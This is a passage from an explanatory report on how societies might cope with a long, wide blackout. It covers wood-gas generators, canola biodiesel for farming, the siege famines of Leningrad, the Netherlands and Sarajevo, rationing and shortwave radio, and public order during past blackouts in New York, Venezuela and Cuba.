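Cars could also replace some of the missing generators. For *Wood Gasification in Catastrophes*, Williams, Croft and colleagues (2025) jacked up a 2004 Ford Falcon, removed its rear wheels and connected one hub to a generator by a shaft. The car produced a steady 20 kilowatts, with water misted onto the radiator to help cool it. The driver had to correct the throttle by hand whenever the load changed, and the frequency briefly moved by about 3 hertz from the normal 50, which could damage sensitive equipment.

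The same car also ran a woodchipper. It used 0.96 megajoules (MJ) of petrol to chip 700 grams of dry wood, which contained 7 MJ. Williams and colleagues assume that half of this energy ends up in the gas:

3.5 ÷ 0.96 ≈ 3.7

The chips would return nearly four times the energy used to chip them. But the test used very little wood, and a knot jammed the machine and stalled the engine partway through. The car ran on petrol, and nobody turned the chips into gas. The ratio also leaves out the work of felling, hauling and drying the trees.

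Williams and colleagues then ask whether cars could power the world's water and sanitation systems, which use 1,200 terawatt-hours a year, about 4% of all electricity. They calculate that this would take 9.6 million cars to generate electricity and 3.5 million more to chip wood. Enough older cars exist, and building the gasifiers would take about seven months. Woodchippers are scarcer, with an estimated 3.2 million in the world. The engine oil in warehouses and shops would last three to five months, but draining oil from other cars and changing it less often could extend that to four years or more.

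Wood might be a tighter limit than any of these. A small gasifier and generator typically burn about 1.2 kilograms of dry wood per kilowatt-hour, so the full amount of electricity would require:

1,200 billion × 1.2 kg ≈ 1.4 billion tonnes of wood a year

That is around 70% of all the wood people now cut worldwide, much of it with machines. A single 100-megawatt waterworks would need 5,000 cars running at once and about 2,900 tonnes of wood a day.

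Emergency supplies are much more realistic. About 20 such cars, each running ten hours a day, could pump 15 litres of drinking water per person for a city of a million, using some five tonnes of wood. Williams and colleagues also suggest that cars could drive pumps and mills directly, so no generator would be needed and frequency would not matter.

### Growing fuel for tractors in New Zealand

Farmers could also keep their diesel tractors and grow the fuel. Matt Boyd, who runs the New Zealand consultancy Adapt Research, has studied this with colleagues including Nick Wilson, a public health researcher at the University of Otago. New Zealand imports all its refined fuel, and Boyd, Ragnarsson and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating imported fuel dependency in agricultural production*, ask how little it would need to feed its 5.1 million people if imports stopped. They consider one food at a time:

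| Food | Land (hectares) | Diesel for farming and a 20 km round trip to processing (million litres a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 117,000 | 5.4 |
| Potatoes | 84,000 | 12.3 |
| Milk | 642,000 | 38.7 |

Potatoes need the least land, but wheat needs less than half as much fuel. Growing the wheat would require 24% of New Zealand's grain land and about one litre of diesel per person a year. The country normally burns 3.7 billion litres of diesel a year, and its planned 21-day reserve would hold 213 million litres. In theory, that reserve could fuel wheat growing for decades, but the diesel would spoil long before then, and hospitals, lorries and other users would compete for it.

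The proposed replacement is biodiesel from canola, an oilseed crop. A hectare yields 3,100 kilograms of seed, 40% of which becomes oil. A litre of oil weighs 0.909 kilograms, and Boyd and colleagues deduct 10% because biodiesel contains less energy:

3,100 × 0.4 ÷ 0.909 × 0.9 ≈ 1,228 litres

Wheat takes 43 litres of diesel per hectare, so one hectare of canola can fuel about 28 hectares of wheat. About 4,600 hectares of canola, or about 1% of New Zealand's grain land, would be enough for the whole country, including the fuel needed to farm the canola. One existing plant already presses roughly enough seed, but the Otago Daily Times' *Biofuel seen as way to boost NZ’s resilience vs catastrophes* reports that local canola is used only to make food oil.

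These figures depend on today's yields, including 9.9 tonnes of wheat per hectare, which needs a lot of fertiliser. If wheat and canola yields both halved, the country would need twice as much wheat land and about four times as much canola land. The canola would take up roughly 18,000 hectares, which is under 4% of the country's grain land.

By the same arithmetic, the invented wheat county could run all its machines on fuel from 3,500 hectares of canola, or 7,000 hectares (7% of its land) if yields halved. Oxen might eat 3% to 25% of its harvest and would need thousands of new drivers. For a mechanised region, growing fuel is therefore a better plan than returning to animals, as long as people can process the crop and keep the tractors working. Making biodiesel requires methanol, which factories usually produce from natural gas or coal. Some older diesel engines can burn filtered, heated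 canola oil instead, but it damages modern ones more easily. Tractors also need tyres, batteries and spare parts. Stored diesel would have to last until the first canola harvest, so farmers would need to sow the crop within months of the blackout.

### Feeding a city from gardens and nearby fields

Growing food close to the people who eat it also saves transport fuel. Boyd and Wilson (2025), in *Resilience to abrupt global catastrophic risks disrupting trade*, studied Palmerston North, a New Zealand city of 91,800 people, close to the median size for a city worldwide. Using aerial images of 96 randomly chosen homes, they found an average of 150 square metres of lawn and open soil that people could plant. Including parks, school grounds and other green spaces, the city has about 730 hectares of plantable land.

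If residents planted three-quarters of this land with peas, the most productive garden crop in the study, they could feed 20% of the population. Planting 1,140 hectares of potatoes next to the city would feed everyone else. The machines for those fields would need about 134,000 litres of fuel a year, which 110 hectares of canola could supply.

Boyd and Wilson assume that electricity, piped water and present-day yields continue, so their city has lost its trade but not its grid. Watering is the biggest difference. They note that crops may need five litres per square metre a day in dry weather, and on the planted garden land that comes to:

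5.5 million square metres × 5 litres ÷ 91,800 people ≈ 300 litres per person a day

This is 20 times the emergency drinking ration, so without powered pumps the gardens would depend mostly on rain. If yields halved, the gardens would feed about 10% of the city, and the potato fields would have to expand to about 2,600 hectares.

Even without tractors, the residents could probably dig that much land. The gardens and fields together would come to about 3,100 hectares, or 690 square metres for each of 45,000 able-bodied people. Digging 100 square metres a day with a spade, each person would finish in about a week. But they would all need spades or similar tools, and planting the potatoes would require over 6,000 tonnes of seed tubers. Larger cities with many apartment blocks have less garden land per person, and their nearest spare fields may be too far to reach on foot.

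## What sieges show about hunger and rationing

Potatoes take three or four months to grow, so a city planting its first fields would have to live until harvest on whatever food officials could find and share out. Leningrad in 1941–44, the western Netherlands in the winter of 1944–45 and Sarajevo in 1992–96 all lost most of their food, fuel and electricity at once. Hunger killed at least a fifth of Leningrad's people and about 1% of those in the largest Dutch cities, but there was no mass starvation in Sarajevo.

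### Leningrad, 1941–44

German troops cut the last land route into Leningrad, now St Petersburg, on 8 September 1941, trapping between 2.7 and 2.9 million people. Four days later the city had enough flour and grain for 35 days, meat for 33 and fats for 45, according to *Famine of 1941-42*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of the city (encspb.ru). Officials made the flour and grain last longer by cutting the bread ration five times between 2 September and 20 November.

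*Workers at War* (Bidlack, 1991) lists the rations. The monthly death totals come from *Seeing like a Starving State* (Hass and Lomagin). They are burials up to November, an estimate for December, and deaths reported by the secret police after that. The calorie figures are based on 1.9 kcal per gram of bread, but the real bread provided less because it contained fillers such as cellulose.

| Period | Factory worker's daily bread | Dependant's daily bread | Burials or deaths per month |
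|---|---|---|---|
| Late July 1941 | 800 g (1,520 kcal) | 400 g (760 kcal) | 3,700 |
| Late September | 500 g (950 kcal) | 250 g (475 kcal) | 7,800 |
| October | 400 g (760 kcal) | 200 g (380 kcal) | 9,400 |
| Late November | 250 g (475 kcal) | 125 g (240 kcal) | 11,400 |
| December, until the 24th | 250 g (475 kcal) | 125 g (240 kcal) | About 42,000 |
| January to March 1942 | 350 g, rising to 600 g | 200 g, rising to 400 g | About 91,000 |

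People were also entitled to a little oil and sugar. *The mothers have eaten unripe grapes*, a medical paper on the descendants of Holocaust survivors, gives a dependant's full ration that winter as 460 kcal a day, but puts the real amount closer to 300.

Leningrad used up much of its fuel before the worst of the cold. Before the siege, two-thirds of its electricity came from outside the city. When the siege began, the city's own power stations raised output by 62% to keep weapons factories running. Public transport stopped in mid-December, and the last large factory lost power around the 20th. Most homes had no heating, running water or working sewers. Bidlack thinks that if the power stations had kept to their August output, much of the city could have had electricity and water all winter.

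Estimates of deaths in the siege of Leningrad range from 630,000, in ENN's *Starvation and Future Cardiovascular Disease*, to 1.5 million, the upper limit given by encspb.ru. The History Reader's *Siege of Leningrad* puts the toll at 700,000 to 800,000, or one person in every three or four, while Bidlack favours a little over a million. Many refugees who died in the city were never registered, and some families hid bodies to keep using the dead person's ration card. Some historians also count people who died during or soon after evacuation.

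Lorries began bringing food to Leningrad across frozen Lake Ladoga in November 1941, and officials raised the bread ration on 25 December. More than half a million people left across the ice between January and April 1942, and others left by barge in the summer. By the end of 1942 only 637,000 civilians remained. About 276,000 people had planted private vegetable plots averaging roughly 66 square metres, and factories ran larger farms outside the city. By November 1942 the city had a four-month food reserve. Trains returned in February 1943, a year before the siege ended.

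### The western Netherlands, 1944–45

In September 1944 Allied troops freed the southern Netherlands but failed to cross the Rhine. The western cities, still under German occupation, lost their coal from the southern mines. A rail strike, a German embargo on inland shipping and then ice on the waterways kept out most of their food. The western region had 4.3 million people, including 1.8 million in Amsterdam, Rotterdam and The Hague. Amsterdam's homes lost electricity and gas in October and its trams stopped, though piped water mostly kept running.

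Before the war, a Dutch manual labourer ate about 3,260 kcal a day. The official ration had fallen below 750 kcal by the end of November 1944 and reached 500 in January, according to *Infant and child mortality in the Netherlands 1935–47* (de Zwarte, Ekamper and Lumey, 2023). The ration rose slightly and then fell to its lowest point in late April, when the Allied advance cut the western Netherlands off from the farms of the north-east.

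Most people ate more than the ration. Many, especially women, walked or cycled to farms to barter for food. Between a third and a half of city schoolchildren got at least three extra meals a week from soup kitchens, and relief groups sent more than 40,000 children to foster families in the north-east. The health service still enforced basic hygiene, which helped prevent major epidemics.

*War- and famine-related excess mortality among civilians in the Netherlands, 1944–1945* (Ekamper, Bijwaard and colleagues, 2020) estimates about 16,800 excess deaths in the three largest cities from September 1944 to May 1945. This was just under 1% of the cities' population and includes about 550 people who died when Allied aircraft bombed The Hague by mistake. Deaths in these cities were about 2.4 times the normal number. For the six largest western cities, de Zwarte and colleagues cite an estimate of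 23,000 excess deaths, most of them probably from hunger and related diseases. Older estimates of famine deaths range from 10,000 to several tens of thousands.

Deaths had already peaked in March when Allied aircraft began dropping food on 29 April 1945. They dropped about 11,000 tonnes by 8 May, or nearly four kilograms for each of the three million people then in need. Allied lorries also began delivering food on 2 May, under a truce with the German occupiers, who surrendered three days later.

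### Sarajevo, 1992–96

Bosnian Serb forces surrounded Sarajevo in April 1992 and besieged it for almost four years. Between 350,000 and 400,000 people lived there for most of that time. A local doctor recalls in *Health care in Bosnia and Herzegovina before, during, and after 1992–1995 war* that the hospitals ran out of basic surgical supplies within three months and later lost power and water. Electricity, gas and piped water came back only now and then, so people queued at springs and at a brewery's well, often under fire.

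An international airlift to Sarajevo began in July 1992 and delivered about 160,000 tonnes of supplies in 12,886 flights by January 1996. The flights averaged ten a day and brought about a third of a kilogram per person daily, which would have provided a little under 1,200 kcal if it had all been flour. Some of it was medicine and equipment, and the flights stopped for months at a time, so people also needed food from road convoys, smugglers and gardens. From mid-1993, people could carry more food through a tunnel that soldiers had dug under the airport. *Famine Foods*, a review of what people eat when normal food runs out, reports that Sarajevans relied heavily on wild plants, mushrooms and lichens.

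Estimates of the number killed in the siege range from about 11,000 to 14,000, including soldiers. Nearly all of them died from shells, bullets and other violence. The doctor remembers patients dying in the first winter of cold and malnutrition as well as wounds, so hunger killed some people, and these counts may miss them. Normal supplies returned with the peace agreement at the end of 1995.

### How quickly hunger kills

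No single number of calories separates survival from death. It depends on how little people eat and for how long, as *One Page in the History of Starvation and Refeeding* explains. A rough calculation shows how the two are connected. Suppose an adult can lose 10 kilograms of body fat, each kilogram of which holds about 7,700 kcal, and uses 1,800 kcal a day by resting as much as possible. On 500 kcal a day the fat would last:

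10 × 7,700 ÷ (1,800 − 500) ≈ 59 days

On 1,200 kcal a day, body fat would last about 128 days. The body also burns muscle and gradually uses less energy, so many people live longer. Someone who is thin, ill, cold or doing heavy work would have less time.

In both famines, mass deaths began roughly two or three months after official rations fell below 750 kcal a day. In Leningrad, a dependant's bread ration fell below that level at the start of September. The first starvation deaths came in late October, according to a book by the historian Sergey Yarov, and deaths in the city rose steeply in December. In the Netherlands, the whole ration fell below 750 kcal by the end of November, and deaths from hunger rose sharply after January.

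Deaths also took months to fall after food supplies improved. About 3,000 people a day were still dying in Leningrad in the first three months of 1942, compared with about 105 before the war, even though rations were rising. At the Kirovskii tank factory, more than half of the starvation deaths came in March and April, after the government had ordered weakened workers to resume production. Dutch doctors recorded the last hunger deaths in July 1945, almost two months after liberation.

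People can survive for months on about 1,500 kcal a day. In an experiment at the University of Minnesota in 1944–45, 36 men ate about 1,570 kcal a day for 24 weeks. They lost around a quarter of their weight, but none died. They were young and healthy and had warm rooms and medical care, so an ordinary population would do worse. If a city had enough grain to give each person 600 grams a day for three months, cutting the ration to 450 grams, or about 1,575 kcal, would make it last four months. At 215 grams, or 750 kcal, it would last more than eight months, but many people would die before it ran out.

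Hunger was most dangerous for babies and the old, and it killed men sooner than women. In Leningrad, male deaths outnumbered female deaths until March 1942, although the city had more women. In the three big Dutch cities, the death rate among babies tripled during the famine, mostly because of diarrhoea and other digestive diseases. It rose fourfold among children aged one to four, but from a much lower starting point. Doctors listed hunger as the cause of 8,290 deaths, about 97% of them among people aged 15 or older. The famine killed far more babies than were counted in these figures, because doctors usually recorded the disease instead.

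Pregnancy became far more dangerous in Leningrad. About 30% of babies born there in February 1942 died soon after birth, and 9.1% of women giving birth died, compared with 0.15% in January 1941. *How much schizophrenia do famines cause?* reports that the city's recorded births fell from 66,604 in 1940 to 12,987 in 1942.

### Why the death rates differed so much

Regular food deliveries from outside made the biggest difference to how severe hunger became. The length of the siege explains little, since Sarajevo's was the longest and had the fewest hunger deaths. Deliveries kept hunger there much less severe than in Leningrad. In the Netherlands, people could still reach farms that had food. In Leningrad, almost nothing got through between the end of the barge season and the first lorries on the ice, and for weeks afterwards the ice road carried too little.

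Cold made the shortage worse in Leningrad, where the first siege winter was one of the coldest on record and people in unheated rooms needed more calories to stay warm. But the Dutch also had a severe frost and very little fuel, so cold can't explain most of the difference.

Rationing was less equal in Leningrad, where factory workers got twice as much bread as dependants and people in the hottest workshops got three times as much. Bidlack estimates that 34% to 42% of the population starved, but only 20% to 25% of power-station workers did. About 15% of Communist Party members starved in the first half of 1942. Nobody starved at one linseed oil factory, because the workers ate the stock. A worker's ration card was so valuable that about 800,000 people still had one in January 1942, when most factories had stopped.

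Sharing the bread equally would not have prevented the famine, however. In December about 837,000 people received workers' rations. If 2.5 million people were still in the city and everyone else received 125 grams, an equal share would have been:

(837,000 × 250 + 1,663,000 × 125) ÷ 2,500,000 ≈ 167 grams

That is only about 320 kcal. Equal rations would have helped dependants, but everyone would still have been starving. In the Netherlands, adult rations did not vary by occupation during the famine, and relief groups gave extra food to the thinnest children. De Zwarte and colleagues suggest that this is why deaths among older children rose less than in most other famines.

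Evacuation saved many people in Leningrad, but much of it came too late. About 636,000 people left before the railway closed, while many who couldn't work stayed behind and shared the remaining food. The gardens also came too late to help people starving in the first winter, when the famine was at its worst. They helped the city get through the second winter, when it had far fewer people to feed.

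### From a siege to a wide blackout

These cities all depended on outsiders who still had food. The Soviet government could send flour to Lake Ladoga from regions the Germans had not reached, and the aircraft that supplied Sarajevo flew from countries at peace. In a worldwide loss, a city would have to rely on its own stores and on farms within reach. Even with working airports, an airlift would do little for the largest cities. The Sarajevo flights carried about 12 tonnes each, so giving ten million people 600 grams of grain a day would take nearly 500 flights a day.

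Unlike in a siege, no army would surround a city in a blackout. Lorries could bring in grain until the fuel ran out, then people could use carts, and residents could walk to places with food. The western Netherlands is the closest comparison for a city near productive farms. A city that imports most of its food by sea could end up more like Leningrad, because residents who left might not be able to reach anywhere that could feed them.

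Leningrad and the Netherlands already had rationing when famine began. Leningrad had rationed food from 1930 to 1935 and started again seven weeks before the siege. The Dutch system dated from 1939 and covered nearly all food by April 1941. Most rich countries would have to create paper cards and lists of residents while their computers were down, and fraud would be hard to prevent. Hass and Lomagin report that Leningrad issued only 15,000 fewer cards in January 1942 than in December, although at least 100,000 people had died or left. Officials would also have to keep essential workers alive. Of the 109 gravediggers Leningrad's burial service employed at the start of the war, 49 died of hunger.

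Leningrad is evidence that a large modern city can lose a quarter or more of its people, with most of the deaths within a year, even with a working government and some food arriving. This gives some support to predictions that most people would die in a long blackout, but not to a figure of 90%. If people had kept dying at the rate of early 1942 for a full year, about 1.1 million would have died, or 44% of 2.5 million. The rate would have been higher if no food had come across the lake, so a death toll near 90% would require almost no food to reach people for months.

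Mass starvation took time to set in during the sieges, so if power returned within weeks, as some expect, a city with a month's food and careful rationing could get through the outage with few deaths from hunger. It would still need water and medical care. The sieges aren't evidence of how likely a worldwide blackout is.

Researchers who think everyone could be fed without industry can point to Sarajevo and the Dutch cities, where most people survived for months with little or no electricity at home. Leningrad's recovery in 1942 also shows how quickly people can learn to grow vegetables. But none of these cities fed itself, and in 1941 the Soviet Union had grain that it could not get to Leningrad in time.

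## Whether government and public order would hold

In a long blackout, a government would have to ration grain, reserve diesel for farms and send city workers to the harvest without the phones, databases and payment systems it normally uses. It might maintain public order and still fail to feed people, so order alone is a poor measure of whether a government is working.

### What officials would need

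Before a ministry can move grain, it has to find out which silos are full and reach the people who can open them. It also needs lists of residents, staff and suppliers, which are now mostly kept on servers. It could print these lists from copies on a few laptops if someone had made the copies beforehand and kept them nearby. In 2022 Ukraine copied state records to cloud servers abroad to protect them from missiles, but a government without an internet connection could not use such copies.

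Officials would compete with farmers for fuel. Suppose a city of a million people has 500 police, fire and ambulance vehicles, each burning 20 litres of diesel a day:

500 × 20 × 365 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 3.7 litres per person a year

That is more than a sixth of the world's stored diesel per person, and supplying food and water alone would use nearly all of those stocks in a year. Petrol vehicles and foot patrols would reduce the demand for diesel, but police could not drive as much as they do now.

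Government also depends on staff coming to work. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, about 250 of roughly 1,700 New Orleans police officers were absent without permission, although the flood had stranded some. In a long blackout, staff would stay away to look for food or protect their families. Giving them food at work would help. If 5% of the city's people did essential jobs and each had a household of three, feeding those households would take 90 of the city's 600 tonnes of grain a day.

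### The German study of a two-week blackout

In 2011, the German parliament's technology assessment office published the best-known study of how these problems would combine. *The consequences of large scale blackouts*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls it the most comprehensive analysis of the subject its author had found. In the study, Thomas Petermann and his colleagues imagined a blackout that began without warning, covered several German states and lasted at least two weeks. In their scenario, the rest of the country still had power and could send help.

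| Sector | First day | By the end of the first week |
|---|---|---|
| Phones and internet | Most services fail within minutes or hours | Backup power runs out at larger exchanges |
| Transport | Electric trains stop, city streets jam, most filling stations can't pump fuel | Little traffic apart from vehicles with priority for fuel |
| Water | Pressure falls and many taps run dry | People depend on emergency wells, and sewers block |
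| Food | Many shops close | Shops run out, and officials have to distribute food |
| Health care | Hospitals run on generators, many surgeries and pharmacies close | Care largely collapses |
| Money | Cash machines and card payments fail | Cash runs short, though the banks' central systems still work |

Petermann and colleagues concluded that within a few days the authorities would be unable to supply people in the affected area with essential goods. Public safety would be at risk, and the state would fail in its constitutional duty to protect life and health. They thought that even with all available help, the state could only soften the effects, and that a collapse of society would be hard to prevent.

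The timeline for supplies is well argued, but the conclusion about society is more speculative. No German blackout had lasted two weeks, so the study is based on shorter outages, published research and expert opinion. In November 2005 heavy snow cut off about 250,000 people in the Münsterland region, some of them for several days, and neighbours and emergency services coped without serious disorder. But that outage was much smaller, and help was close by. The study also dates from a time when more German homes had telephones powered by the exchange.

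### The loss of offline alternatives

Since then, people have become less able to work without computers, according to *When digital systems fail* (2026). The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, produced the report with the UN disaster office and the Paris university Sciences Po. It mainly argues that emergency plans assume staff can switch to manual methods, but these methods often fail in a large outage. Hospital staff who have only ever used electronic records can't find a patient's history, and bank branches without cash can't serve customers.

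The ITU team develops this argument in three scenarios. In one, damage to undersea cables leaves a region offline for three weeks. Administrators try to go back to shortwave radio and hand-carried documents, but the radio equipment is gone and nobody remembers how to use it. Rumours spread about which banks still have money. In another, a heatwave disables data centres and phone masts, and officials can't send a public alert because the alert system depends on both. They turn to radio, but many people never hear the warning.

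These scenarios are illustrations, and ITU says their figures are not predictions. The claim that offline skills have disappeared rests mainly on the judgement of the participating experts, without a survey of how many hospitals or councils could still work on paper. Such skills can survive if someone funds the training, as in aviation, where some pilots now train specifically to fly without satellite navigation. *Digital risks* (2026), the United Nations press release for the report, lists maintaining offline skills and setting up robust fallback systems among its priorities.

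Tonga's government kept working after a volcanic eruption in January 2022 broke the country's only international telecommunications cable. Repairs took five weeks for that cable and 18 months for the one between Tonga's islands. The government used satellite links and had help from Australia and New Zealand. It also had a small population to look after, and electricity returned to the main island much sooner than the cable did.

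Phones would fail early in a blackout even if nothing had damaged them. In UN News' *UN leads call to prepare ‘for when digital systems fail’*, Kamal Kishore, who heads the UN disaster office, said that most telecom towers have nine hours of backup power and that cash machines stop working when the towers do. Many towers have less. A UK Energy Research Centre review of how outages affect society found little information on how far mobile phones and the internet would work in a prolonged one. It suggested that the harm might rise suddenly when telecoms backup ran out.

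### Shortwave radio, ration books and cash

Shortwave radio is the best substitute for long-distance links. Its signals (about 3 to 30 megahertz) are bent back towards the ground by the ionosphere, a layer of electrically charged gas high in the atmosphere, so a message can travel hundreds or thousands of kilometres without a mast, cable or satellite in between. A typical 100-watt set runs on a car battery, which a solar panel can recharge.

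The main limit is speed. Suppose a basic link carries 1,200 bits a second and each of 400 districts sends the capital a daily report of 2,000 characters, at 8 bits per character:

400 × 2,000 × 8 ÷ 1,200 ≈ 5,300 seconds

Sending the whole country's daily reports on grain, fuel and disease would take about an hour and a half, so one shortwave channel could carry them all. Sending a list of a million residents, at 50 characters each, would take almost four days. Governments could therefore use shortwave for orders and stock reports but would need to keep their records locally. Solar storms can disrupt the signals for hours or days, and anyone with a receiver can listen to unencrypted messages.

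Many countries already have part of such a network. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency runs a shortwave programme called SHARES, which links stations at government agencies, companies and volunteer groups. Licensed radio amateurs own many more sets and know how to use them. A government needs only a few broadcasting stations with generators to reach the public, because most cars have a radio and many homes have a battery-powered one. However, several European countries have closed their long- and medium-wave transmitters, which covered large areas from a few sites.

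Paper ration books can replace a database of purchases:

1. Clerks register each household and give every member a book of dated coupons.
2. Each household signs up with one shop, so the shop knows how much food it needs.
3. The shopkeeper cuts out a coupon with each sale, which stops people from using it twice.
4. The shop hands in its coupons to get the same amount of new stock.

Requiring shops to hand in ration coupons for new stock lets officials detect theft, because a shop that sells food without coupons can't replace it. But setting up the system takes time. Britain had planned rationing before the war, yet it began just over three months after some 65,000 enumerators registered civilians in September 1939. A city with a month of food would need something faster, such as stamping identity cards or handing out cooked meals. Printing blank ration books in advance would save several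 weeks. Cuba has an advantage because its households have used ration books since 1962, though the state now supplies much less food through them.

People could use cash for the remaining trade. The Dutch central bank advised people in 2025 to keep 70 euros per adult at home for a three-day failure of electronic payments. At that rate, an adult would need about 700 euros for a month. Roughly 1.6 trillion euros in banknotes are in circulation, about 4,600 per euro area resident, but a large share is abroad or in savings, and many households have few notes. Banks would have to hand out notes using paper records of each customer's balance.

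People can also trade on credit. In 1970 a strike closed Ireland's main banks for more than six months, and people kept paying each other with cheques that nobody could cash until the banks reopened. Shopkeepers and publicans knew their customers well enough to judge whose cheques were good. But Irish shops had plenty of food, and people expected the banks to reopen. Neither condition would be certain in a worldwide blackout.

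### Cooperation and looting

Public order would also depend on whether people accepted rations and waited their turn. Enrico Quarantelli and Russell Dynes, sociologists who helped found the Disaster Research Center in the United States in 1963, spent decades studying how people behave after floods, earthquakes and explosions, and found that panic was rare. Survivors usually rescued and fed each other before any officials arrived, and most emergency workers stayed at their posts. Looting was much less common than people expected, and news reports often exaggerated it. After Hurricane Katrina, many widely repeated stories of murders in the New Orleans Superdome also turned out to be false.

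People who expect disorder can point to exceptions. Looting was widespread on the Caribbean island of St Croix after Hurricane Hugo in 1989, and the United States sent troops to stop it. Chile sent soldiers to the city of Concepción for the same reason after an earthquake in 2010. Quarantelli accepted that some looting occurred in St Croix and New Orleans. He thought looting was likely when a very destructive disaster struck a place with deep inequality, a lot of petty crime, and police whom residents considered corrupt or ineffective.

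Another weakness of disaster research as a guide to a long blackout is that most of the disasters Quarantelli and Dynes studied were local and brief, and survivors could expect help within days. Sharing scarce food makes more sense when people expect more to arrive soon.

### Blackouts in New York, Venezuela and Cuba

Power cuts themselves have produced both results.

| Blackout | Length | Conditions | Public order |
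|---|---|---|---|
| New York, November 1965 | Up to 13 hours | Mild evening | Very little crime |
| New York, July 1977 | About 25 hours | Hot night, high unemployment, recent police cuts | About 1,600 shops looted or damaged, over 1,000 fires, about 3,800 arrests |
| New York, August 2003 | About 29 hours | Hot afternoon, crime at a low level | About 850 arrests, fewer than on a normal summer day |
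| Venezuela, March 2019 | Up to a week in much of the country | Hot weather, economic collapse | Severe looting in Maracaibo, less elsewhere |
| Cuba, October 2024 to December 2026 | Repeated national collapses lasting days, with daily cuts in between | Shortages of fuel, food and water | Frequent protests and arrests |

Venezuela's blackout began on 7 March 2019, when the lines from its largest hydroelectric dam failed. Pumps stopped, and some people in Caracas collected water from a pipe that drained into a polluted river. A doctors' network counted more than 20 deaths among hospital patients. About three days into the blackout, looting began in Maracaibo, the country's second-largest city. Local business leaders said looters attacked about 500 businesses, and shop owners complained that police and soldiers did little to stop them. Hyperinflation had made Venezuelan cash almost worthless,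 so many shops accepted only dollars, which poorer people didn't have. President Nicolás Maduro stayed in power, although dozens of countries had already recognised his rival.

Cuba's ordeal has lasted much longer. Castillo's *Cuba Faces Another Nationwide Power Outage as Energy System Crumbles* (2026) reports that the recent series of national grid collapses began in October 2024, and that the one on 14 July 2026 was the tenth in roughly two years and the fifth of 2026. By the start of December, the total for 2026 had reached nine, according to Navarro's *Power Outage Sparks Protest Outside Municipal Government in Palma Soriano* (2026). Adding the five before 2026 gives 14 in just over two years. Counts differ slightly. CBS News' *Cuba's power grid collapses again, leaving millions without electricity* (2026) describes the failure of 18 September as at least the sixth since President Trump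 cut off fuel to the island in January, while Jamaica Observer's *Cuba hit with seventh major blackout of the year* (2026) counts it as the seventh of the year.

Engineers have restarted Cuba's grid after each collapse. In July they reconnected the whole country within two days (Torres, 2026, *Cuban National Power Grid Restored After Countrywide Blackout*), but the grid failed again two days later. The power shortage between collapses has been harder on people. Navarro reports that Cuba was short 1,700 to more than 2,000 megawatts each day in November, and that many parts of the eastern municipality of Palma Soriano get three hours of electricity a day. One district there had none for over 15 days after a transformer exploded. Families can't keep food cold or get water from electric pumps.

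Cubans have protested often. In early July, Havana residents banged pots and shouted for the lights to come back on (CNA, 2026, *Protests break out in Havana as Cuba struggles to restore electricity*). The Cuban Conflict Observatory, a monitoring group, counted 1,415 street protests that month, about 46 a day. In mid-November, after more than a week without power, people in the Havana suburb of Calabazar set fire to a bridge. The electricity came back soon afterwards, and the government sent party officials and security forces (Salinas, 2026, *Residents of Calabazar, Boyeros Take to Streets After Prolonged Power Outage*). Palma Soriano's latest protest was on 1 December. Police there had detained two opposition activists in November for "propaganda against the constitutional order".

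Navarro, Salinas, Castillo and Torres all write for CubaHeadlines, an outlet hostile to the government, and much of its account of the protests comes from activists and social media. Even so, their articles describe a state that still has police, sends officials to calm a neighbourhood and restarts its grid. The government has kept control for more than two years while failing to provide reliable electricity, water or food.

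### What explains the difference

New York was violent during the 1977 blackout and calm during the 2003 one. Heat and length can't explain the difference, because both blackouts came in hot weather and the 2003 one lasted longer. Darkness is a more plausible explanation, but at best a partial one, because most of the 1965 blackout was also at night and it was peaceful. The 1977 blackout began after 9:30 p.m., while shopkeepers in 2003 had several hours of daylight in which to lock up.

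New York changed more between 1977 and 2003 than the blackouts differed from each other. In 1977 the city was close to bankruptcy, had laid off thousands of police officers two years earlier, and had very high unemployment in the districts that suffered most. By 2003 crime had fallen sharply, and the police had made new emergency plans after the attacks of September 2001. Because these changes happened together, comparing the two blackouts can't separate the effect of policing from that of poverty or trust.

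Separate evidence suggests that public order depends partly on policing. In February 2017, police in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo stopped patrolling in a dispute over pay. Looters emptied shops and more than 100 people died violently in about a week, although the electricity was on. In Maracaibo, too, the looting grew while the security forces stood back. Cuba's experience suggests that a government without much public trust can prevent a general breakdown if its police remain loyal and it can still restore some electricity.

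None of these cases involved a total loss lasting months. New York's blackouts lasted about a day and Venezuela's main one about a week, and most Cubans have had at least some electricity between collapses. Puerto Rico waited much longer for its grid to be restored, but it had federal money and supplies from the mainland. Hunger would probably strain public order most, and it takes weeks to become severe. North Korea's government survived a famine that killed hundreds of thousands of people, so even extreme hunger doesn't always bring down a state. But that government could still feed its army, and the country had some electricity and food aid from abroad.

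### Trust, inequality and local decisions

Jehn and colleagues list high trust, low inequality and decentralised decisions among the things that help a society through a global catastrophe. All three could plausibly help in a blackout. People who trust officials are more likely to hand over surplus grain, and those who think food is being shared fairly have less reason to steal it. A mayor with the authority to open a warehouse can do so even when the capital can't be reached.

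The evidence on whether government and public order would hold is suggestive, and much of it comes from the Covid-19 pandemic. Countries with more trust in government and in other people, and with less corruption, tended to do better early in the pandemic. Among non-island places, those with more equal incomes had fewer excess deaths. The review also cites research finding that societies with broader political participation and shared authority tended to do better during a cold period in the sixth century.

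A pandemic is an imperfect comparison, because governments could still pay people to stay at home, hold meetings online and publish daily instructions. Trusting and equal countries are often rich as well, so it is hard to separate the effects of trust, equality and wealth. In the historical cases, researchers have to infer trust and participation from incomplete records.

The review by Jehn and colleagues drew on 152 documents, 75 from a database search and 77 that they and invited experts added without a common search method. They counted a factor if a single document linked it to resilience, whether the support was data, a model or only an argument. This is a reasonable way to collect ideas in a young field, but it can't show how much any factor matters. They also report that a clear hierarchy between levels of government makes coordination easier, which is a point against decentralisation.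 Governments can combine hierarchy with decentralisation if local officials know in advance what they may decide alone and which supplies they must share with other districts.

### National plans for a long blackout

In November 2026, after a week of failures in American computer systems, Matthews described in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack* how the government would respond to the worst kind of cyberattack. The United States grades cyber incidents from zero (white) to five (black), with black meaning an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, the stability of the government or American lives.

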